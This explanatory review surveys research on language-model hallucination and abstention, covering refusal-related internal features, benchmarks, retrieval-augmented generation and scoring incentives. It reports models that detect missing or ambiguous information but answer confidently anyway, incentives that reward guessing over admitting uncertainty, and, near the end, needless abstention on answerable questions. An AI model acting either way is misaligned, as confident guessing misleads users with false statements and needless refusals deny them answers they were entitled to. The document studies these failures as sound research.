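This mechanism responds to names, but a model can recognise a name without having stored the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku names "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. His name activates some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's does. These features suppress the refusal, and inhibiting them strongly enough makes the model decline. It also declines, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

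The mechanism should therefore fail most often when the training text mentions a subject often enough to make its name familiar, but not often enough for the model to store the fact being asked about. A famous university's founding year could be such a fact. Unfamiliar subjects are safer in this respect because nothing suppresses the refusal.

This account is incomplete. The interventions in Claude 3.5 Haiku had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Activating the features for unfamiliar names also wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

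Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal about the answer rather than the name. Using questions that Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, had answered rather than declined, they compared its internal activity just before right and wrong answers. One feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random wrong answer and a random right answer in the correct order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same feature responds to news reports in which the cause of a fire is still unknown. The model therefore contained some information about its errors before it made them, but it still answered.

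### Recognising an ambiguity without asking about it

A signal for unfamiliar names doesn't help with "Who played Annie?", which is ambiguous because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 real search questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of which were ambiguous. They asked each model to answer every question and, in a separate test, to say whether the question was ambiguous.

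When asked directly whether questions were ambiguous, most models correctly labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer, they typically did so more than 95% of the time, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The two Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only for about 5% of ambiguous questions. Models asked for clarification even less often when they were given Wikipedia passages with the question.

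The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. A model that randomly labelled 65% of all questions as ambiguous would be right about roughly 65% of the ambiguous ones without recognising any ambiguity. GPT-4 instead tended to label questions as clear, and identified only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones. A reply that names the actress in each version of *Annie* is also useful, but it counts as a direct answer rather than a clarifying question.

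The tested models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested asked for clarification much more often, though the gaps in their prompts may have been more obvious.

Su and Cardie suggest that models answer because human raters reward replies that seem useful. Their experiment doesn't test this, but it shows that a model's answer to an ambiguous question is poor evidence of whether the model can recognise the ambiguity.

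### Measuring the preference for answering

A model's preference between answering and declining is visible before it produces any text. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this preference in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They divided the vocabulary into two sets. The abstention set contains tokens that begin replies such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", which the researchers collected from the models' own replies to unanswerable questions. The commitment set contains every other token. The commit-abstain margin for a question x is

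Δ(x) = z_c − z_a

where z_c is the highest score of any token in the commitment set and z_a is the highest score of any token in the abstention set. The model favours answering if the margin is zero or more. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. At a temperature of 1, its best answering token was therefore exp(3.25), or about 26, times as likely as its best abstaining token.

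The researchers calculated the margin for 1,000 items from each of three datasets. One contains questions with no definitive answer, one pairs questions with passages that may not answer them, and one contains questions that lack a document needed for a chain of reasoning. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. It separated the two with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 across models and datasets. But on average, 27% of unanswerable questions still had a margin of zero or more, which was too high for the model to decline. This share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

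On held-out test data, these models favoured answering 30% of the unanswerable questions and declining 32% of the answerable ones, so a general bias towards answering doesn't explain all their errors. Raising the score of every abstaining token would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second.

### Early commitment and late correction

Because each layer adds to a running sum, the margin is also a sum of contributions from the attention heads and MLP layers:

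Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + …

Here vₖ is the contribution of component k, and κ is the combined contribution of the embeddings and fixed offsets. A positive contribution favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining. If the earlier layers contribute 6 in total and the last few contribute −4, the margin is 2 and the model answers.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that matter most in four steps:

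1. They gave every attention head and MLP layer a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and kept the model's own weights fixed.
2. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. From that starting point they continued twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate.
4. They kept the components that resisted. If a gate stayed open despite the pressure to close it, they labelled the component commitment-promoting. If it stayed closed despite the pressure to open it, they labelled it abstention-promoting.

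Most gates moved in the direction the pressure pushed them, so the researchers treated the corresponding components as irrelevant. They call the remaining components the Commit-Abstain Circuit. These made up 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%, and about a quarter of them were MLP layers.

The margin in favour of answering grew similarly through the first 80% of the layers whether the model eventually answered or abstained. After that, it fell sharply when the model correctly abstained, but kept rising until about 90% of the way through when the model wrongly answered. Components that promoted answering also tended to come earlier than those that promoted abstaining. On this account, the model produces a signal against answering, but it arrives late and is often too weak to reverse the accumulated margin.

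Changing the components' strength gave some support to this account. When the researchers multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to three, the share of unanswerable questions that the models favoured answering fell from 30% to 20%, and the share of answerable questions that they favoured declining rose from 32% to 42%. Multiplying the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effect, and almost eliminated wrong refusals at a factor of ten. But multiplying the abstention-promoting components by even 1,000 left many wrong answers.

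The labels can be misleading, however. The gates respond to the difference between a component's average contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions, regardless of whether the component pushes towards answering or abstaining. Suppose a component contributes 0 on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones. Opening its gate helps to separate the two, so the procedure would label it commitment-promoting, although its only effect is to favour abstaining. This may help to explain why removing the commitment-promoting components flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, the reverse of what one would expect from the label. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this result as evidence that these components maintain the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. The build-up of the margin across layers is better evidence for late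 correction, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

A further experiment showed that the models contain more information about answerability than they use. The researchers trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components. It made the right decision for 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and cut wrong refusals from 32% to 13%. A classifier trained on the same number of other components scored 69.4%, about the same as the margin. The circuit-based classifier also improved decisions on two datasets it was not trained on, by an average of 6.9 percentage points across these ten models and two larger ones.

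These results concern questions that have no answer or whose answer is missing from the supplied text. They don't explain wrong answers to answerable questions, such as one about a birthday the model has never seen. The abstention set may miss less common ways of declining. Some unanswerable questions may be recognisable from their wording, so part of the signal may reflect phrasing rather than missing information. The margin at the first token is also less informative for models that write long reasoning before they answer.

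### Whether reasoning helps

Written reasoning gives a model a chance to notice a gap before it answers. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), tested whether models use that chance. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with unknown answers, false premises, outdated information or missing details. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give their dog after a vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Asking for clarification or pointing out the problem counts as abstaining.

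No model did well on all the datasets. Some abstained on nearly every question in a set about things nobody knows, but on almost none in a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

Reasoning training made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science. They often invented the missing details, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer generally made abstention even worse. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem. A language model judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human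 labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

Tülu 3 is a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, so the effect of each stage on abstention can be measured. Post-training as a whole improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing details. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, reduced abstention.

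Later studies agree that reasoning models often detect that information is missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that they register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to report this. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues compared reasoning models with their ordinary versions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), using questions from *AbstentionBench* and school mathematics problems that lacked one number. They told the models that information might be missing and to abstain if it was. The reasoning models still abstained less reliably than they answered, while the reverse was true of the ordinary versions. Yet the reasoning models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their written reasoning, then carried on, for example by trying to solve the problem again.

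The same study found that people recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The setup favoured people, because they first had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to raise the problem themselves. Su and Cardie found that models also do better when asked directly whether a question is answerable.

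Reasoning training doesn't have to reduce abstention. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models with a reward for correct answers and correct abstentions, and a penalty for continuing to reason after determining whether information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer. The training questions came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model with only three billion parameters that learned to decline and then identify what was missing. The model also declined more unanswerable questions on two benchmarks it had not seen in training.

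*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that training two models on incomplete problems didn't make them worse at hard mathematics. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3 solved 86.89% of the problems after this training, compared with 86.44% before it, and a DeepSeek model solved 77.78%, compared with 76.67%. These gains amount to two and five problems out of 450, too few to show that the training made the models better at it.

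Most of this evidence comes from small open models or from models released by early 2025, so it doesn't establish how often the largest models of 2026 abstain. It does show that the effect of reasoning training depends on what developers reward.

### Why guessing wins under the usual scoring

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines those 40 questions, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 64 and makes 36 false statements on average. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, because some answer always has a chance of being right.

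OpenAI's own models illustrate this on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by correct answers would put o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini made almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it abstained instead of guessing. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

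"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may score 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair reply with some false statements scores 5 or 6.

Test scores influence which models and training methods developers choose. The same scoring can also act on a model directly if developers use it as a reward. In a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model generates several replies to the same question, and each reply gets an advantage of

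A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the reply's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. Suppose that, of ten replies, five say "I don't know" and five guess, and one of the guesses is right:

| Reply | Number | Advantage, no credit for abstaining | Advantage, half credit for abstaining |
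|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 1 | +3.00 | +2.03 |
| Wrong guess | 4 | −0.33 | −1.09 |
| "I don't know" | 5 | −0.33 | +0.47 |
| Average of the five guesses | | +0.33 | −0.47 |

Without credit for abstaining, "I don't know" scores the same as a false answer, so guessing becomes more likely even though it fails four times out of five. With half credit, abstaining becomes more likely instead. The example is consistent with the drop in abstention in the last stage of Tülu 3's training, though that drop could have other causes.

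### Stating the cost of an error

If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns t and an error earns 0, a model with a probability p of being right should answer only if p is greater than t. Penalising errors creates the same incentive. With a penalty of L and no points for abstaining, the expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is positive if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which equals t:

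| Penalty L | Equivalent credit t | Expected score, 10% guess | Expected score, 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

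They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As in the GPT-5 results described earlier, the system abstained if the model judged its own two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores without and with this check:

| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
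| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, so a developer who wanted to lead an accuracy ranking would have a reason to leave it out. When the rule was stated, the check improved every score. However, when the rule set no penalty for errors, the system chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so the small gains in that column don't come from the same check.

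Without the check, stating a penalty of 1 also raised the scores of all four models. Grok 4's score rose the most, from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models adjusted too little. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely say how confident a chatbot should be before it answers. A wrong expansion of PGGB does little harm, while a wrong capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous, and the chatbot usually has to infer the risk from the question. A model that follows stated rules well could still guess too often when nobody states one. The experiment shows that the usual scoring penalises a method that reduces false answers, but it didn't involve training any model with open rubrics, so it can't show whether a model trained that way would also guess less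 when no rule is stated.

### Asking the same question several times

The consistency check works because a guess tends to change when the model answers again. Semantic entropy, the measure by Farquhar and colleagues, extends the idea to ten answers grouped by meaning. Some invented results show what it can detect:

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Japan? | Tokyo ten times | 0 |
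| When is a private person's birthday? | Ten different dates | 2.30 |
| Of which tribe was this chief? | Lakota 4, Apache 3, Nez Perce 2, another 1 | 1.28 |
| Who was the first woman to walk in space? | Alexei Leonov ten times | 0 |

A program that withheld answers with an entropy above 1 would catch the invented birthday and the ambiguous question about the chief. It would still give the answer "Leonov", because entropy measures only how much the answers differ. Lowering the temperature makes this problem worse, because the samples become more alike but no more accurate.

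The SimpleQA results suggest how common such errors are. In the test without a stated rule, the share of wrong answers equals the score at L = 0 minus the score at L = 1. The check reduced this share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, so about a third of their errors remained, as with GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share fell only from 30% to 20%. Claude had already declined about a third of the questions without the check, which may have removed many of its less consistent guesses. Some errors may also have remained because the model wrongly judged two different answers to be consistent.

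Repeated sampling is also a poor test of whether a question has an answer. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.53 for telling answerable from unanswerable questions, barely better than chance. This is probably because a model can be consistent in either case. Ten replies saying that the passage doesn't contain the answer have a semantic entropy of zero, and so do ten identical correct answers.

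## Whether supplying context prevents hallucination

If missing context causes hallucination, supplying the context should prevent it. The user can include more information in the prompt, a search program can add documents to it, or the model can ask for what it needs.

### Adding the missing detail

In Sadi and colleagues' tests on paired questions, selective risk was still 39.1% when the prompt named its subject. A fuller prompt specifies which fact the user wants, but the model still has to recall it from its weights.

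The same limit applies when the model asks for the missing context. The models in that study asked for clarification, or gave no answer, on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. If the user had supplied the missing name each time, and the models had then done as well as they did on the full questions, correct answers would have risen from 31.8% to about 52% of the incomplete questions. Wrong answers would also have risen, from 34.5% to about 47%, because the models would have answered questions they had previously declined and gotten some of them wrong. This is a rough estimate, because the questions the models didn't answer may have been easier or harder than the rest.

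In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program picks passages from the web or a private collection and places them in the prompt with the question. The model can then copy the answer if the passages contain it.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages that contain an answer from passages that are merely on the right topic. A question has sufficient context if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. A plausible answer is one that could answer the question, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a location.

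Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error code is named after. A passage saying that the room was at CERN is sufficient, while one explaining that a mistyped address can cause a 404 error is relevant but insufficient. The story about the room is probably a legend, but the definition of sufficiency doesn't require the text to be true. A program can therefore check for sufficiency without knowing the right answer, which makes the definition usable in practice.

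Joren and colleagues also consider ambiguous cases. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. For "What sport does Mia play?", they also count a text as sufficient if it says that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball, because it covers both readings. A model given this text still can't determine which Mia the user means.

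Human annotators labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts as sufficient or insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels. Checking only whether the context contained the right answer matched 81%. Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to label 1,452 questions from three benchmarks. It labelled the context sufficient for 77.4% of questions in FreshQA, which has hand-picked supporting web pages, but for only 44.6% in Musique, where an answer requires up to four linked facts.

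### Error rates with sufficient and insufficient context

The most reliable comparison uses the 115 pairs that people had labelled, 63 of them sufficient and 52 insufficient. All the models date from 2024:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient | Declined, sufficient | Selective risk | Wrong, insufficient | Declined, insufficient | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 4% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 79% |
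| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 13% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 15% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 18% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 26% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 78% |

We calculated the selective risks from the other figures. They are much higher for every model when the context is insufficient, although all five models declined at least half of those questions. The groups are small, and they contain different questions, so part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. GPT-4o gave eight wrong answers in each group.

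Sufficient context didn't eliminate errors. Joren and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to combine facts that were all in the text, especially when the question required several steps or arithmetic. In other cases the document contradicted the benchmark's answer key, so a model that followed the document was marked wrong.

Insufficient context didn't always lead to errors either. On the three larger benchmarks, the leading models answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient context correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the models supplied a missing fact from their weights. One question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The passage lists the film's actresses but not their other roles, so a model has to remember that one.

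Newer models can still hallucinate when the context doesn't contain enough evidence to answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tests models in Japanese and English, and many of them made claims in these cases that fitted the context but weren't supported by it. Claude Sonnet 4 was notably good at abstaining in both languages.

### Why relevant text can produce more wrong answers

Adding retrieved passages to the prompt makes models decline fewer questions. Joren and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. For GPT-4o the share fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. Declining less often is an improvement where the passages contain the answer. But for Mistral 7B on the Musique dataset, adding passages raised correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8%, while wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%. Most of the gain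 in correct answers was matched by a fall in declined questions.

Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying result for Gemma, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. The first rate covers all the questions and the second only those with insufficient passages, which may be harder. But difficulty can't explain the whole rise. Questions with insufficient passages made up at least 22.6% of each benchmark, so even if all of Gemma's errors without context had been on those questions, its error rate on them would have been at most about 45%.

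Joren and colleagues suggest that any context makes a model more confident, though they didn't test this. The mechanisms behind abstention make it plausible. Suppose a model doesn't know which laboratory had room 404, and its best abstaining token scores 2 points higher than "MIT", the top-scoring answer (these numbers are invented). A passage on the history of the web mentions MIT. Attention heads can copy "MIT" to the end of the prompt, where it fits the question because it is a famous institution. If this adds 3 points to its score, "MIT" leads by 1 point and the model names it, even though the passage contains no evidence for that answer. A passage full of names that fit the question could therefore be more harmful than no passage.

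The review *SoK* (2026) cites tests in which legal research tools that use retrieval hallucinated at rates of up to 33%, despite vendors' claims. Besides insufficient passages, it attributes such failures to documents that contradict one another and to models' tendency to overlook information in the middle of a long text. If a program searches repeatedly, an early false claim can also enter a later query and retrieve more text on the same mistake.

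The user's wording also affects which passages a system finds. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that paraphrases of one question could retrieve different documents, and that this happened more often for questions whose answers varied at random. On some questions, retrieval replaced a consistent error with an inconsistent one, which is easier to detect by repeated sampling.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some errors to remain. *Innovation* (2026) treats the model and its document collection as one system that has observed both the training text and the documents. This system can still assign some probability to statements found in neither, so a larger collection doesn't by itself prevent hallucination.

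### Deciding when to withhold an answer

Models sometimes answer correctly even when the context is insufficient, so a system that declined whenever it judged the context insufficient would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. A simple statistical model used both to predict the risk of hallucination, and the system declined to answer if that risk was above a chosen threshold.

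When Gemma answered only the HotpotQA questions it was surest of, adding the sufficiency label to the model's confidence raised the share of its answers that were correct by more than 10%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same benchmark, the gain was over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma on Musique, adding the label did not improve the results.

Training a model to decline was less successful. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 Musique questions, replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". The model then declined only 1–2% of test questions, compared with 11.8% before, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. A version trained without any "I don't know" answers never declined, so the four fifths of examples left unchanged evidently taught the model to answer.

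### When a document contradicts the weights

Suppose a passage says that the capital of Japan is Kyoto. The model's weights favour "Tokyo", but its attention heads can copy "Kyoto" from the passage. The model adds both contributions to the same running sum, so the stronger one determines its answer. If recall adds 6 points to "Tokyo" and copying adds 4 to "Kyoto", the model answers "Tokyo". For the founding year of a little-known college, recall might add only 1 point to the right year, so a passage that added 4 points to a wrong year would override it. On this simplified account, false documents are most likely to mislead the model where its own knowledge is weak, which is also where people most need documents.

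False or irrelevant text can displace knowledge that a model has. Joren and colleagues cite Wu and others, who studied questions that models answered correctly from their weights but not reliably once the retrieved text changed. They also cite Xie and others, who deliberately created passages that conflicted with a model's knowledge, either by replacing a name in a passage with a wrong one or by having a language model write a new passage supporting the wrong name.

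Copying from retrieved documents can help or harm the same system. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) tested a program that writes reports on chest X-rays, with and without reports from other patients to draw on. Clinical F1, which measures how well the findings match those in a reference report, was 0.201 from the image alone. It rose to 0.402 when the retrieved reports were relevant and fell to 0.043 when they described a clinically different case. The program behaved much the same in both conditions, as its reports shared findings with the retrieved ones 91% of the time when these were relevant and 100% when they were mismatched.

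Much of this was literal copying. With relevant reports retrieved, 95% of the program's reports contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the reference, and the longest run was 70 words. None of the reports written from the image alone contained such a run. Retrieval helped in 55 of 100 cases by recovering a correct finding that the program had otherwise missed. But even relevant reports led to what the paper classes as retrieval-induced hallucination in 76% of cases, compared with 98% for mismatched ones. The experiment shows a system following documents without checking whether they apply. It doesn't show how a model handles a conflict between a document and the knowledge stored in its weights, because here the retrieved text conflicted with an image that was also part of the input.

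No fixed rule about whether a model should trust its context or what it learned in training would work. A model should follow the user's lease over its general knowledge of leases, and a current news report over training data that ends two years earlier. If the user asks what a document says, the model should report its contents even if they are false, such as a claim that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. But it shouldn't follow a retrieved web page that gives the wrong dose of a drug, or rely on another patient's X-ray report. Users seldom say which source takes precedence, so the model usually has to infer it.

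### Current rates without search

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures what they can recall without help. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software. The models get no documents or search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. The test defines the hallucination rate as

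wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

This leaves out the questions a model gets right, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The test also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, with a net score of 46. These figures are enough to work out the others approximately:

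| Model and version of the test | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |

The selective risks here leave out partly correct answers. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku each answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Haiku has a far lower hallucination rate because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer, but a far higher selective risk because it knew so little that most of the answers it gave were wrong. The 2026 version drops questions that had become too easy, so rows from different years aren't strictly comparable.

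Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score is no higher than 46, so it answered at most about half of the questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

Developers' own tests use other denominators. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on a multilingual test of factual knowledge, the model was wrong on 12.1% of questions and unsure on 55.2%, which leaves about 33% correct. Artificial Analysis's formula would give a hallucination rate of 18% for the same results. On questions with a false premise, the model rejected the premise 80% of the time.

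### Current rates with search

Search reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. According to press accounts of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, 5.8% of the model's responses contained at least one major error when it could browse the web, and 10.9% when it couldn't. With browsing, only 0.8% of individual claims were wrong; the rate per response is higher because each response makes many claims. The prompts resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are much easier than the questions from Artificial Analysis. OpenAI has since released several newer models.

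A response can also pass such a test without helping the user. For example, research agents have written well-cited reports on a question the user had not asked.

The choice of grader also affects these rates. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a program that rewrites unsupported claims in answers based on retrieved text. When a Qwen model graded the original and repaired answers, the share judged to contain hallucinations fell by 28 percentage points. For the same answers, the drop was 21 points with Llama as the grader and only 1.5 with Gemma. Deleting unsupported claims lowered the judged rate more than rewriting them did, but it could also remove true information from the same sentence.

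### Telling a model to flag what is missing

In the earlier example, a user asks "When does the attached lease end?" without attaching a lease. A model told to "answer accurately" may point out that the lease is missing, but the instruction doesn't rule out giving a date. A model told to "state what is missing before answering" has to address the missing lease first. Once it has written that there is no lease, that sentence becomes part of its context and makes a date less likely to follow.

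The second instruction may work better because models often detect that information is missing without saying so, as Su and Cardie found with ambiguous questions. But if the question is complete, the same instruction still implies that something is missing, so the model may report a gap that doesn't exist.

None of the experiments described here compares these two instructions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a design that could test instructions of this kind. It compares a model given no instruction to abstain with a model told to abstain if the evidence is insufficient, and tests each with and without a separate program that blocks answers exceeding a threshold. In one test, the context is always empty and any reply other than an abstention counts as a hallucination, even if it is true, so the score measures whether the model abstains rather than whether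 its answers are accurate.

Similar instructions seem to help only partly, as Kirichenko and colleagues found. Artificial Analysis tells every model that declining is better than answering wrongly, yet when Claude Fable 5.1 didn't give a correct answer, it still gave a wrong one about two thirds of the time. That instruction concerns confidence rather than missing information, so asking the model to say what information is missing might work better.

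Stronger instructions also risk making models abstain needlessly more often. *LIT-RAGBench* measured how often models abstain even though the documents contain the answer, and found large differences between models. It also cites a study in which Claude was the most prone to needless abstention among the models tested. *LIT-RAGBench* suggests that some models abstain because they are bad at using the evidence.

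Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because most queries are complete. In Malaviya and colleagues' labels, 18.3% of queries are incomplete. If an instruction made a model flag 80% of these and 10% of the complete ones, it would flag 146 out of 1,000 queries correctly and 82 needlessly, so more than a third of its flags would be mistaken. If the model declined every query it flagged, 82 users with complete queries would get no answer. If it instead stated the supposed gap and answered under an explicit assumption, those users would only have to read an extra sentence.

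A system can also search again for information that its first search missed. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which one component compares the question with the retrieved passages and a draft answer, then lists what is missing. In the paper's example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the component requests a new search for "rashes" or "adverse events".

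Google reports that this system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly, even when it had to choose among four document collections. Accuracy on factual benchmarks was up to 34% higher than with standard retrieval. These are a vendor's own results, and the system also plans its searches and rewrites queries, so they don't isolate the effect of listing what is missing. They also don't show how many of the remaining 9.9% of questions got a false answer rather than a statement that no answer was found.
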